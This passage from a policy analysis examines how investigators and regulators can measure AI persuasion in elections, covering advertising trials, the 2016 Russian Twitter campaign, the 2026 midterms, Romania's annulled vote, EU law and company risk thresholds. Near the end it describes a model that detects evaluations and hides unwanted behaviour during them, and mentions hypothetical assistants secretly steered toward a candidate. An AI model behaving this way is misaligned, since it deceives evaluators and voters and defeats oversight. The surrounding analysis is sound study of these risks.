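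Outsiders could take over some of these tasks. A regulator could draw the random groups and keep its own copy of the list. Acronym did not keep a full list of its treatment group, and the researchers recovered only part of it, from a file an employee happened to have saved. That part excluded everyone over 55. The regulator could also place test accounts in both groups to check that the company was really withholding the content. It could require the company to register every trial in advance, so that the company could not publish only the reassuring ones.

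Quick publication would be harder to guarantee. Allcott and colleagues' results on the 2020 US election appeared in a journal in March 2026, after the next presidential election.

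## Inferring influence from exposure records and election results

A withholding trial has to start before the campaign it measures, so investigators who discover a covert campaign afterwards have to work from records of who saw the content and what those people did next. The obvious method is to compare them with people who did not see the content. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, called this "straightforward" and reported improvements of up to 300% among people who had seen an advertisement. Lewis and colleagues found that figure suspiciously high, because it would mean that companies were buying far too little advertising.

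### People who see a message already differ

In the 2013 version of their paper, Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show to one person. Each extra sale earns $30 in profit, so the advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. The advertiser targets people who already had a 10% higher chance of buying than everyone else. They calculate that this existing difference is about 600 times the effect of the advertisement.

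The figure of 600 is right only if 10% means ten percentage points. If it means that targeted people are 10% more likely than others to buy the product anyway, and 5% of others buy it, the difference is half a percentage point, or 30 times the advertisement's effect. An investigator who compared viewers with non-viewers would still credit the advertisement with 31 times as many sales as it caused.

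Adjusting for known differences helps only if almost nothing is left out. In Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign, a profitable advertisement raised spending by 35 cents a person. If an unrecorded difference between viewers and non-viewers accounted for one ten-thousandth of the variation in spending, then by the formula for R², it alone would make their spending differ by $1.50 a person.

Advertising platforms add to the problem by choosing the people most likely to respond. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical jewellery company where 0.02% of people who never saw its advertisements bought something, compared with 0.9% of those who saw one and 2.8% of those who clicked. These figures are poor evidence that the advertisements worked, because nearly all the people who never saw one were men, who rarely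 buy this jewellery, and those who clicked were much more likely to belong to the company's loyalty club.

### eBay and Facebook check the method against trials

eBay found out how wrong such estimates can be by switching off some of its search advertising, the paid links that appear beside a search engine's ordinary results. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first used regression, a statistical method that relates one quantity to another while holding others constant. Before the test, 10% more spending on advertisements went with about 9% more revenue. Controlling for region and date cut this to 1.3%, which would still have made the advertisements very profitable.

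The researchers then stopped most search advertising for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US media markets. They had drawn candidate markets at random, then used an algorithm to match the test markets with others that had similar sales trends. Sales were 0.66% higher where the advertisements continued, a difference that chance could easily explain.

| Method | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| Regression without controls | Over 4,100% |
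| Regression with controls for region and date | Over 1,400% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%) |

The regression with controls implied that each dollar of advertising brought back about $15. In the experiment it brought back 37 cents.

eBay paid for each click, so its spending rose whenever more people were looking for things to buy. Many of them would have come to eBay anyway. When the company stopped advertising on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the traffic still arrived through free links. Advertising did increase purchases by new and occasional customers, but frequent customers, whom it did not affect, accounted for most of the cost.

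Better data and more sophisticated methods do not necessarily solve this. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomized advertising trials on Facebook, with more than 5,000 recorded characteristics of users and campaigns. They set aside each trial's comparison group and tried to recover the trial's result by comparing the remaining users who had seen the advertisement with those who had not.

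One method, matching, estimated each user's chance of seeing the advertisement and compared viewers with non-viewers who had a similar chance. The other used machine learning to predict who would see the advertisement and who would respond, then checked whether the errors in the two predictions were related. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which a campaign increased an action among people who saw it.

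| Action | Randomized trial | Matching | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

In 75% of 1,673 comparisons, the machine-learning estimate differed from the trial's result by more than chance could explain. The errors went in both directions, so an investigator could not correct them by dividing every estimate by a fixed number. Among campaigns that actually raised final actions, such as purchases, by about 60%, the middle half of the machine-learning estimates ranged from −1% to 182%.

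Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook does not keep all the information that determined who won its ad auctions. Similarly, an AI company's logs may show that a user asked about immigration, but not that she had just argued about it with her brother.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

By surveying people before a campaign, researchers can adjust for many of the differences between those who see its messages and those who don't. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used this approach. The Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, had run accounts that impersonated Americans before the 2016 presidential election. The researchers surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users several times that year and matched their answers to the posts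 in their feeds.

Extrapolating from this sample, they estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But 1% of the sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

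Exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly call his narrowest. He won Michigan by 0.23 points and Pennsylvania by 0.72, and Hillary Clinton needed all three states to win the election.

The interval applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the posts had moved only these users, by 0.78 points, Trump's share of the whole vote would have risen by about 0.16 points and his margin by 0.33 points. That could have decided Michigan but not the other two states. This assumes Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people and the effect was the same everywhere.

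However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for selection bias. Measuring how each person changed removes differences between people that stayed constant, but not those that emerged during the campaign. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, so someone who was coming to favor Trump that summer may have received more Russian posts because they had followed more of his supporters. That would make the posts look more persuasive than they were.

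There could also be a bias in the other direction. People who already preferred Trump could not move towards him, so a group full of them was bound to show little movement in his favour. The results were much the same when the researchers controlled for initial preference, but they still warn against confidently calling the relationships causal.

The evidence on issues is not very precise. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarization, the researchers could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to 10 percentage points on an evenly divided vote.

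The records of who received the posts are better evidence than the regressions, because a campaign that mostly reaches a few committed supporters can change few votes, however persuasive its posts are. Eady and colleagues limit their conclusion to Twitter posts, so it does not cover other platforms or the release of hacked documents. Russia may also have benefited from the public alarm about its interference.

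### What reach and engagement can establish

Reach puts an upper limit on direct influence. If fake accounts posting about the tram line reach 300 of the town's 100,000 voters, they can change at most 300 votes, not counting any spillover to other voters. That could not have changed the result if the tram line lost by 8,000 votes, but it could have if the tram line lost by 100. Large reach is much weaker evidence for influence than small reach is against it, since millions of people can see a post and ignore it.

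AI companies and other investigators often grade influence operations by how far their content spreads, using the six-point Breakout Scale. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Most of the posts got little or no visible response.

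Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, published in 2024, scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that those operations failed to attract an audience.

It is weaker evidence about influence operations in general. OpenAI can examine only the accounts it catches, and skilled operators may be harder to catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also warns that such activity seldom stays on one platform and can involve several AI models, so an operation that looks small in one company's records may be part of a larger one.

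Visible engagement can also be a poor guide to audience size. Operators can fake it, as some of these did, and genuine readers often don't react publicly. A high score on the scale would not show persuasion either, since a post can spread because people are mocking it. Many Americans were worried about data centres and electricity bills before these accounts joined in, so a later rise in opposition would not show that the accounts had caused it.

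The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but readers who were persuaded might not know it, or remember which anonymous account persuaded them.

### The argument from the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's main argument that AI persuasion does little outside experiments is based on the midterm results. Republicans spent about 90% of the $187 million that went to AI-generated advertisements. He reasons that if the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

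We can estimate the expected swing by assuming that the AI advertisements worked as well as television advertising, which gained about six votes per $1,000 in the estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. At that rate, $187 million would yield about 1.1 million votes, with about 1,010,000 going to Republicans and 112,000 to Democrats, for a net Republican gain of about 900,000. If turnout in 2026 matched the 2018 midterms, when about 120 million people voted, this would shift the national margin by 0.75 percentage points. Higher turnout would make the shift smaller.

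Polls are not accurate enough to reveal a gain of that size. Morris (2026) calculates in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across the contests he examined. The typical miss since 1998 was 2.8 points in either direction. If AI advertisements had won Republicans 0.75 points that the polls did not register, Democrats would have beaten the polls by 4.25 points without them, but nobody could distinguish this from a case in which the advertisements had no effect.

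The result does exclude very large effects. If misses average 2.8 points in size and follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval for an unregistered Republican gain runs from −10.4 to 3.4 points. At the top of that range, the advertisements would have won about 27 votes per $1,000, more than four times the figure for television. The midterms are therefore fair evidence that AI advertisements did not swing the whole country by five or ten points, but they provide almost no evidence on whether these advertisements worked better or worse than ordinary ones.

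Even this interval covers only effects that the polls missed. If an advertisement won someone over in September, an October poll would already include her new preference, so her change of mind would not contribute to the gap between polls and results. The comparison can detect only persuasion that came too late for the polls, or a change in who turned out.

Morris attributes most of the miss to how pollsters guessed who would vote, since some relied heavily on whether people had voted before. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, and he projected a final margin of 14. By that projection, Republicans did about a point *better* than they had polled among those voters. By Tadepalli's reasoning, that would count as weak evidence that the advertisements had worked.

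The choice of poll matters in the same way. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the final polling average had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points nationally, while their projected lead in the results was about 13. But one firm, AtlasIntel, had them ahead by 14.1. As the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, a gap between polls and results can come from late developments or from faulty polls, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

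It is easy to make the same mistake with individual races. Jon Ossoff, the target of Mike Collins's deepfake in Georgia, beat his polls by almost 10 points. But polls also underestimated the Democratic Senate candidates in Texas and North Carolina by about 9 points, so Ossoff's result doesn't show that the deepfake backfired.

The parties' spending was not random either. A party that expects to lose may be more willing to gamble on a new technology, in which case AI advertising would be correlated with defeat even if it won votes. Comparing races with more and less AI advertising would remove errors common to the whole country, but campaigns choose where to spend according to how a race is going, and eBay's regressions failed for much the same reason.

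An effect too small to show up nationally could still have decided a seat. If every $1,000 of advertising gained six votes, $53,000 would have matched Jake Johnson's 317-vote margin in Minnesota's 1st District. Reversing the 152,162-vote margin in the race for Florida's chief financial officer would have taken about $25 million.

### Opposing campaigns and too few elections

Election results are even less informative when both sides use the same methods. Suppose each candidate's chatbot persuades 50,000 of the other's supporters to switch. AI has then changed 100,000 people's votes, but the totals are the same as if nobody had used it. In 2026, AI spending was too lopsided for the effects to cancel out this way. Democrats could still have offset the effect of AI advertisements with ordinary ones, since AI advertisements accounted for less than 3% of all spending.

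Collecting data from more elections would improve the estimate very slowly. If polling misses have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, detecting a swing of 0.75 points with an expected t-statistic of 3 takes (3 × 3.5/0.75)², or 196, national elections. The United States holds one every two years, so this would take nearly four centuries. AI would also have to remain equally persuasive throughout that period, and the same party would have to keep buying most of the advertisements.

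Counting each race separately does not solve this problem, because polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined, but those misses largely reflect one national error, so the races are not 22 independent tests.

### Romania's annulled election

Romanian authorities acted without waiting for an estimate of lost votes. In the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put below 10%, came first with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. According to intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December, a coordinated TikTok campaign for him involved some 25,000 accounts, and one person paid about $381,000 to users who promoted him.

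Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI, which it said had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. The court did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

Georgescu's result could not provide that estimate. The argument that TikTok must have worked because he did far better than the polls is Tadepalli's argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness. The polls may have missed supporters he already had, and some viewers may have sought out his videos because they already liked him.

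It is also unclear how many votes the campaign would have had to change to affect the result. The top two candidates go through to a second round. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the campaign would have had to win him a great many votes to get him into the second round. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so the campaign could have decided who faced him by taking slightly more votes from one of those two candidates than from the other.

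Nobody has measured either effect, and nobody could have run a trial once the campaign was over. Investigators could instead look for undeclared payments and coordinated accounts, and establish both from financial and platform records without knowing how anyone would otherwise have voted.

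## What laws and company policies accept as proof

Few rules that apply to AI persuasion depend on how many votes it changed, and most authorities, like the Romanian court, can act on other grounds. Some laws apply when a system distorts people's behaviour or is likely to. Some require companies to look for risks and reduce them. Others forbid specific acts, such as airing an unlabelled deepfake, whatever their effect. A survey experiment may therefore be more than enough evidence under one rule but irrelevant under another.

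### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. The ban has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and an authority has to establish all of them:

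- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- Their behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

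There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The third condition describes a treatment effect, since it compares what people decide with what they would have decided otherwise. But an authority can establish it without a trial. Following EU consumer law, the authority has to show only that the technique is likely to distort the behaviour of an average member of the targeted group. The European Commission says the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test", so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people were misled. The authority can rely on existing research and on what is known about the system's real-life impact. If the manipulation is highly personalized, it can consider particular individuals instead of the average group member.

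Survey experiments could therefore count as evidence, but most have the wrong comparison group for this purpose. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent and based on relevant, accurate information, so an authority would want to know how much the deception added. Suppose a chatbot raises support for the tram line by 12 points with invented passenger numbers and by 10 points with true ones. By the planning rule, a study would need about 310 people per group to compare the version using invented numbers with no persuasion, and 11,250 per group to compare it with the version using true numbers.

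The distortion must also be substantial, but the Commission gives no figure for what counts as substantial. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, the large effect came from an open conversation, and a chatbot that argues openly and truthfully is lawful. The hidden instruction looks much more like manipulation, but it moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, which an authority would struggle to call substantial.

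If an authority can show that a company's *objective* was to distort behaviour, it doesn't have to measure the distortion. An instruction like the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa would be some evidence of that objective. The ban doesn't require intent, since it also covers systems that learned to manipulate people during training without anyone wanting them to.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in a case about an election. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says that the effects on individuals must always be material. A lie that changes someone's vote in a referendum on a tram line doesn't immediately make that person ill or poorer. Wider harm to society can add to the harm to individuals, and the number of people affected matters, so a court might still consider the effect on the referendum's result. No experiment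 can settle whether this counts as significant harm, because that depends on which interests the law protects. A case against a chatbot that persuaded people to buy worthless shares would be much easier, since bank records would show the losses.

Available measurements could thus show that a technique changes decisions, but evidence about votes would probably not be enough to apply the ban. This is uncertain because the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. About a year after the ban began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

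Enforcement was also scattered. Ireland, for example, proposed dividing it among its central bank, media regulator, data protection authority and workplace commission. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus regulation. This gave the European Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model. These include the best-known chatbots. The AI Office's powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The regulation also added bans to Article 5 from 2 December, but ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes them as covering intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

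### Duties to look for risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "actual or foreseeable" negative effects of their services on elections and civic discourse, and then reduce the risks. It does not require anyone to prove that harm has occurred. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

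It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function might count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess. If it does not, the assessment could leave out an evening someone spends arguing with ChatGPT about immigration.

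A company can meet the duty to assess risks with the measurements available today. It can combine survey experiments with its own records of how often people discuss politics, and report a wide range of possible effects. Showing that a safeguard works is much harder. Suppose a chatbot moves the vote by 0.1 percentage points and a new safeguard halves this. Detecting the 0.05-point difference would take a trial with 18 million people in each group. OpenAI has enough European users for such a trial, but it can't see how they vote.

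Evidence gathered under one of the two EU laws can also be hard to use under the other. For a chatbot that counts as a very large search engine, the AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and audits made under the DSA. But a recital of the Digital Omnibus limits the use of information obtained under one law to enforce the other, unless the company agrees. If a DSA assessment revealed illegal manipulation, the AI Office would presumably have to request the evidence again under the AI Act.

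The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the models themselves. Companies that make the most powerful models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is "harmful manipulation". The code defines this broadly as enabling someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

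Signatories can test for this in many ways, from automated benchmarks to studies with people. A survey experiment can show that a new model persuades better than the last one, so signatories can readily meet this part of the code. They also have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which depends on how many people the model reaches. In the earlier example of a campaign's chatbot, plausible guesses about reach and persuasion gave totals that differed by a factor of 144.

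### What researchers can demand

Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data if they need it to study risks to society or the measures a company takes against those risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can request data that is publicly accessible on the service.

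The second route offers much less for a chatbot than for a social network, because ChatGPT's conversations are private while most posts on X are public. Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for more useful data, such as how often Europeans discuss an election with ChatGPT and which sources it cites to them. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, also let them request the results of tests on new features. If OpenAI had withheld a feature from randomly chosen users, researchers could ask for the results.

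Researchers could not make OpenAI run such a test, because Article 40 covers only data that a company already holds. They would often have to compare people who discussed politics with ChatGPT to people who did not, the method that failed badly on Facebook's advertising data. With access to logs, researchers could estimate reach much better, but they could rarely tell what those conversations changed.

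Article 40 has so far yielded nothing about ChatGPT because ChatGPT's duties don't begin until January 2027. In the closest example, reported by Vermeulen and Lemoine, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Google's logs record clicks, so the data suit that question better than one about opinions. Some companies have resisted access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

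OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT. The company had announced the expansion of these advertisements across Europe a few weeks before the designation. A repository would show who paid for a message, but not whether the ordinary answers around it favoured a political party.

Badouard (2026) writes in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for") that French and European regulators are hiring data specialists and developing new ways to audit chatbots. France holds the first round of its presidential election on 18 April 2027, about three months after ChatGPT's duties begin. An audit that puts thousands of political questions to a chatbot could find a consistent slant in its answers before the election. The auditors would still have to run an experiment with people to learn whether the slant influenced anyone.

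### Rules about conduct

Many rules apply as soon as someone does a particular thing, and nobody has to measure persuasion to enforce them.

| Rule | What an investigator has to show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on political advertising | A political advertisement had no label, or the advertiser targeted people online without their explicit consent | Advertisements, contracts and targeting records |
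| Florida's 2024 law on AI in political advertising | An advertisement without the required disclaimer used AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, with intent to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue | The advertisement, production files and messages |
| US ban on foreign campaign spending | A foreign national spent money to influence an election | Payment records |
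| US consumer law | A company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | The claim, internal documents and surveys |

These rules can miss influential content. A US federal court held in 2011 that the ban on foreign spending does not stop foreigners from paying to argue about issues rather than candidates, so the ban probably would not cover the Chinese-linked accounts that OpenAI found posting about data centres and tariffs. An American campaign can also legally run a persuasive AI advertisement in Florida if it includes the disclaimer.

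US consumer law is the only one of the four that routinely accepts surveys of what people believed as evidence. Researchers show one group an advertisement and a comparison group a different one, then ask both what they understood. In 1973 a federal appeals court suggested that misleading 10% or 15% of buyers could count as deception. By the planning rule, 450 people per group are enough to detect a 10-point difference, so today's survey experiments easily meet this standard.

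The surveys test whether people formed a false belief, not whether that belief changed what they did. The law is also limited to commerce, so it seldom applies to a campaign's own messages. It could apply to a company that sold an assistant as impartial but secretly instructed it to favour a candidate. The authorities would need the instruction, the company's promises and some evidence that customers cared, but they would not need to show that any votes changed.

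A 2024 California law based its standard on likely effects, restricting deceptive AI content that was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". A survey experiment could have shown whether a deepfake lowered people's opinion of its target, but not how many people would see it. A federal judge struck the law down in August 2025 on free speech grounds.

Enforcing a rule about AI content still requires some measurement, because investigators have to know that AI made the content. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that a computer can recognize it as AI-generated. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the duty applies immediately to systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026, while older systems have until 2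 December 2026.

Marking AI-generated content could help researchers as well as investigators. Lai and colleagues list reliable detection among the first requirements for measuring what AI changes, although they warn that people can easily fake, remove or ignore watermarks. Researchers also need a baseline from before the change. Most earlier evidence on influence operations consists of unsystematic case studies, and marking new content cannot fill that gap.

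A new rule can occasionally serve as an experiment. Lai and colleagues mention proposals to study what happens after sudden policy changes. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when its advertising rules took effect in October 2025. But they stopped everywhere in the EU at once, so researchers have no comparison group there.

### Company thresholds

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main risks of its models and graded each model on it before release. It rated a model "medium" risk if the model's arguments were about as persuasive as typical human writing, and "high" risk if the model could shift most people's beliefs compared with non-AI alternatives.

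That threshold was unusually easy to test because a survey experiment can measure how many people change their minds. In the 2026 contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, almost half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, a larger share than after talking with a human. Whether this counts as shifting most people's beliefs depends on how one reads the threshold.

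In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework tracked only risks that met several criteria, including that they could be measured and could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A changed election result does not easily fit that definition of severe harm.

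The change replaced a test before release with evidence gathered afterwards, mostly from accounts that OpenAI catches. Unlike a survey experiment, this evidence comes from real campaigns, but it is poorly suited to detecting persuasion by an assistant that a company itself has steered. A few months later, OpenAI signed the EU code and so agreed to assess harmful manipulation for the European authorities anyway.

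In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. An experiment can test whether a model changes beliefs and behaviour. For its Gemini 3 Pro model, released that November, Google compared the model's influence on people with that of non-AI material and reported that the model stayed below the company's alert level. Judging whether severe harm would result requires an estimate of how many people would use the model in this way and what they would do as a result, which this kind of experiment cannot supply.

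The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's framework for severe risks set no threshold for persuasion. The company acknowledged the danger but said that nobody yet understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude for influence operations, and it has run persuasion experiments, but under those versions of the framework their results would not automatically have delayed a release.

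In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European companies and put each in a green, yellow or red zone. Under its framework, developers should strengthen a yellow model's safeguards and control its release, and should suspend work on a red model or withdraw it. For persuasion and manipulation, most of the models were yellow and none was red.

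### When one model persuades another

A model must produce significant changes in "human or model opinions" to reach the yellow zone, so some of its listeners may be other models. OpenAI used models as listeners when it tested o1. In one test, o1 played a con artist and tried to get another model to hand over imaginary money. In another, it tried to trick the other model into saying a secret word.

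These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, without recruiting people or facing the ethical problems of deceiving them, and compare each new model with the last. A sudden rise in the score could justify a study with people.

The score alone is weak evidence of how people would respond. A model playing a voter has no neighbours or lifelong party loyalty, and it can't leave the conversation to do something else. It may also give in because its developer trained it to be agreeable. If one persuader wins over 60% of these simulated voters and another wins over 30%, the first is better at persuading that particular model. Running a million conversations would make the percentages very precise, but it wouldn't show whether the same gap exists among humans.

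Developers could check whether scores against artificial listeners predict effects on people by testing the same models on both, but they would need many models. Suppose the two measures had a correlation of 0.5 across 18 models. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.78, so the artificial test might be nearly useless or quite good. Even with a strong correlation, it would only be a cheaper substitute for a survey experiment, and neither would measure reach, the effect of competing messages, or votes.

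A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to detect evaluations, stops its unwanted behaviour during them and resumes it afterwards. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique that Article 5 may prohibit if significant harm is likely. A developer who tested such a model only against artificial listeners could easily conclude that it was harmless.

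## Choosing how much evidence is enough to act

Legislators who write new rules on AI persuasion, and regulators who apply vague existing ones, have to choose an evidence threshold, which is the strength and kind of evidence an authority needs before it acts. Two simple thresholds are common in public debate. Some people want authorities to act only once a study has found a statistically significant effect, while others want them to act unless a study has ruled out harm.

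### Why the two simple rules fail

Imagine that a regulator tests a chatbot on 45,000 people in each group, which is enough to detect a one-point shift in an evenly divided vote. The chatbot either has no effect or moves the vote by 0.1 points, which could decide a very close race. The trial's standard error is 0.33 points. With one-sided 5% tests, she would restrict the chatbot this often:

| Rule | If the chatbot has no effect | If it moves the vote by 0.1 points |
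|---|---|---|
| Act only if the trial finds a significant effect | 5% | 9% |
| Act unless the trial rules out a shift of 0.1 points | 91% | 95% |

Under the first rule she almost never acts, and under the second she almost always does. The chatbot's actual effect changes her chance of acting by only four percentage points, so her choice of rule largely determines whether she acts. With 4.5 million people in each group, the first row would be 5% and 91% and the second 9% and 95%, and it would hardly matter which rule she chose.

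Repeating the small trial every year wouldn't fix the first rule. If she acted on the first significant result, she would take about 11 years on average to restrict the harmful chatbot and 20 to restrict the harmless one.

A larger trial wouldn't make the second rule workable either if "harm" means any effect at all, because no trial can rule out every small effect. The Facebook trial by Allcott and colleagues could not rule out shifts of more than two points in the presidential margin. An authority following the first rule would have left political advertising on Facebook alone, while one following the second would have banned it.

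The rules also give companies different incentives. Under the first rule, a company is safest if nobody measures anything, so it has good reason to withhold its data. The second rule gives it a reason to pay for trials, but only if a harmless product has a decent chance of passing, and if that chance is 9%, the company would do better to spend the money on lawyers.

### Weighing expected harm against cost

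Both rules demand the same proof for a one-line label as for a nationwide ban. An authority can avoid this by comparing what it expects to lose by waiting with what a measure would cost. It should act if

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the measure

If the probability of harm is 5% and the measure would prevent half of it, the left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, times the size of the harm, so the harm has to be more than 40 times the cost. For example, a measure that costs $1 million is worth adopting if the possible harm is more than $40 million. If the measure would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the factor rises to 200.

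Under this rule, each study changes the estimated probability of harm by an amount that depends on the study's power, and no single study has to pass a test. The table starts from a 5% chance that the chatbot moves the vote by 0.1 points and a 95% chance that it has no effect.

| Evidence | Probability of harm | How many times the cost the harm must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 5% | 40 |
| 45,000 per group, no significant effect | 4.8% | 42 |
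| 45,000 per group, significant effect | 8.6% | 23 |
| 4.5 million per group, no significant effect | 0.5% | About 410 |
| 4.5 million per group, significant effect | 49% | 4 |

The smaller trial barely changes the answer whichever way it comes out, so a report that it "found no effect" gives the regulator almost no reason to relax.

The same arithmetic shows when a trial is worth paying for. Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion and the measure costs $20 million. Acting now would save an expected $25 million, which is more than the measure costs, so the regulator should act. After the smaller trial, the expected saving would be $24 million or $43 million, depending on the result. She should act in either case, so that trial isn't worth paying for. The larger trial could change her decision, because if it finds nothing, the expected saving falls to about $2.4 million. That makes it worth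 nearly $16 million to her, if waiting for it does no harm. But that amount is less than $2 for each of the trial's nine million participants, so probably only a company that already reaches those people could run it within that budget.

Estimating the size of the harm is harder. A shift of 0.1 points in the vote changes the margin by 0.2 points. If the margins in competitive races are spread evenly between a ten-point loss and a ten-point win, a chatbot that shifts the vote by this much towards the same party in every race would change the result in about one race in 100. Halving the shift halves the number of changed results, so no effect is small enough to be completely safe.

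Someone still has to put a value on the harm done by one changed result, and the party that gained the seat is unlikely to see any harm. An authority could reasonably value the harm to a fair process equally whichever side benefits, and publish the figure before it knows which side that would be. The cost of rerunning the election gives a rough minimum.

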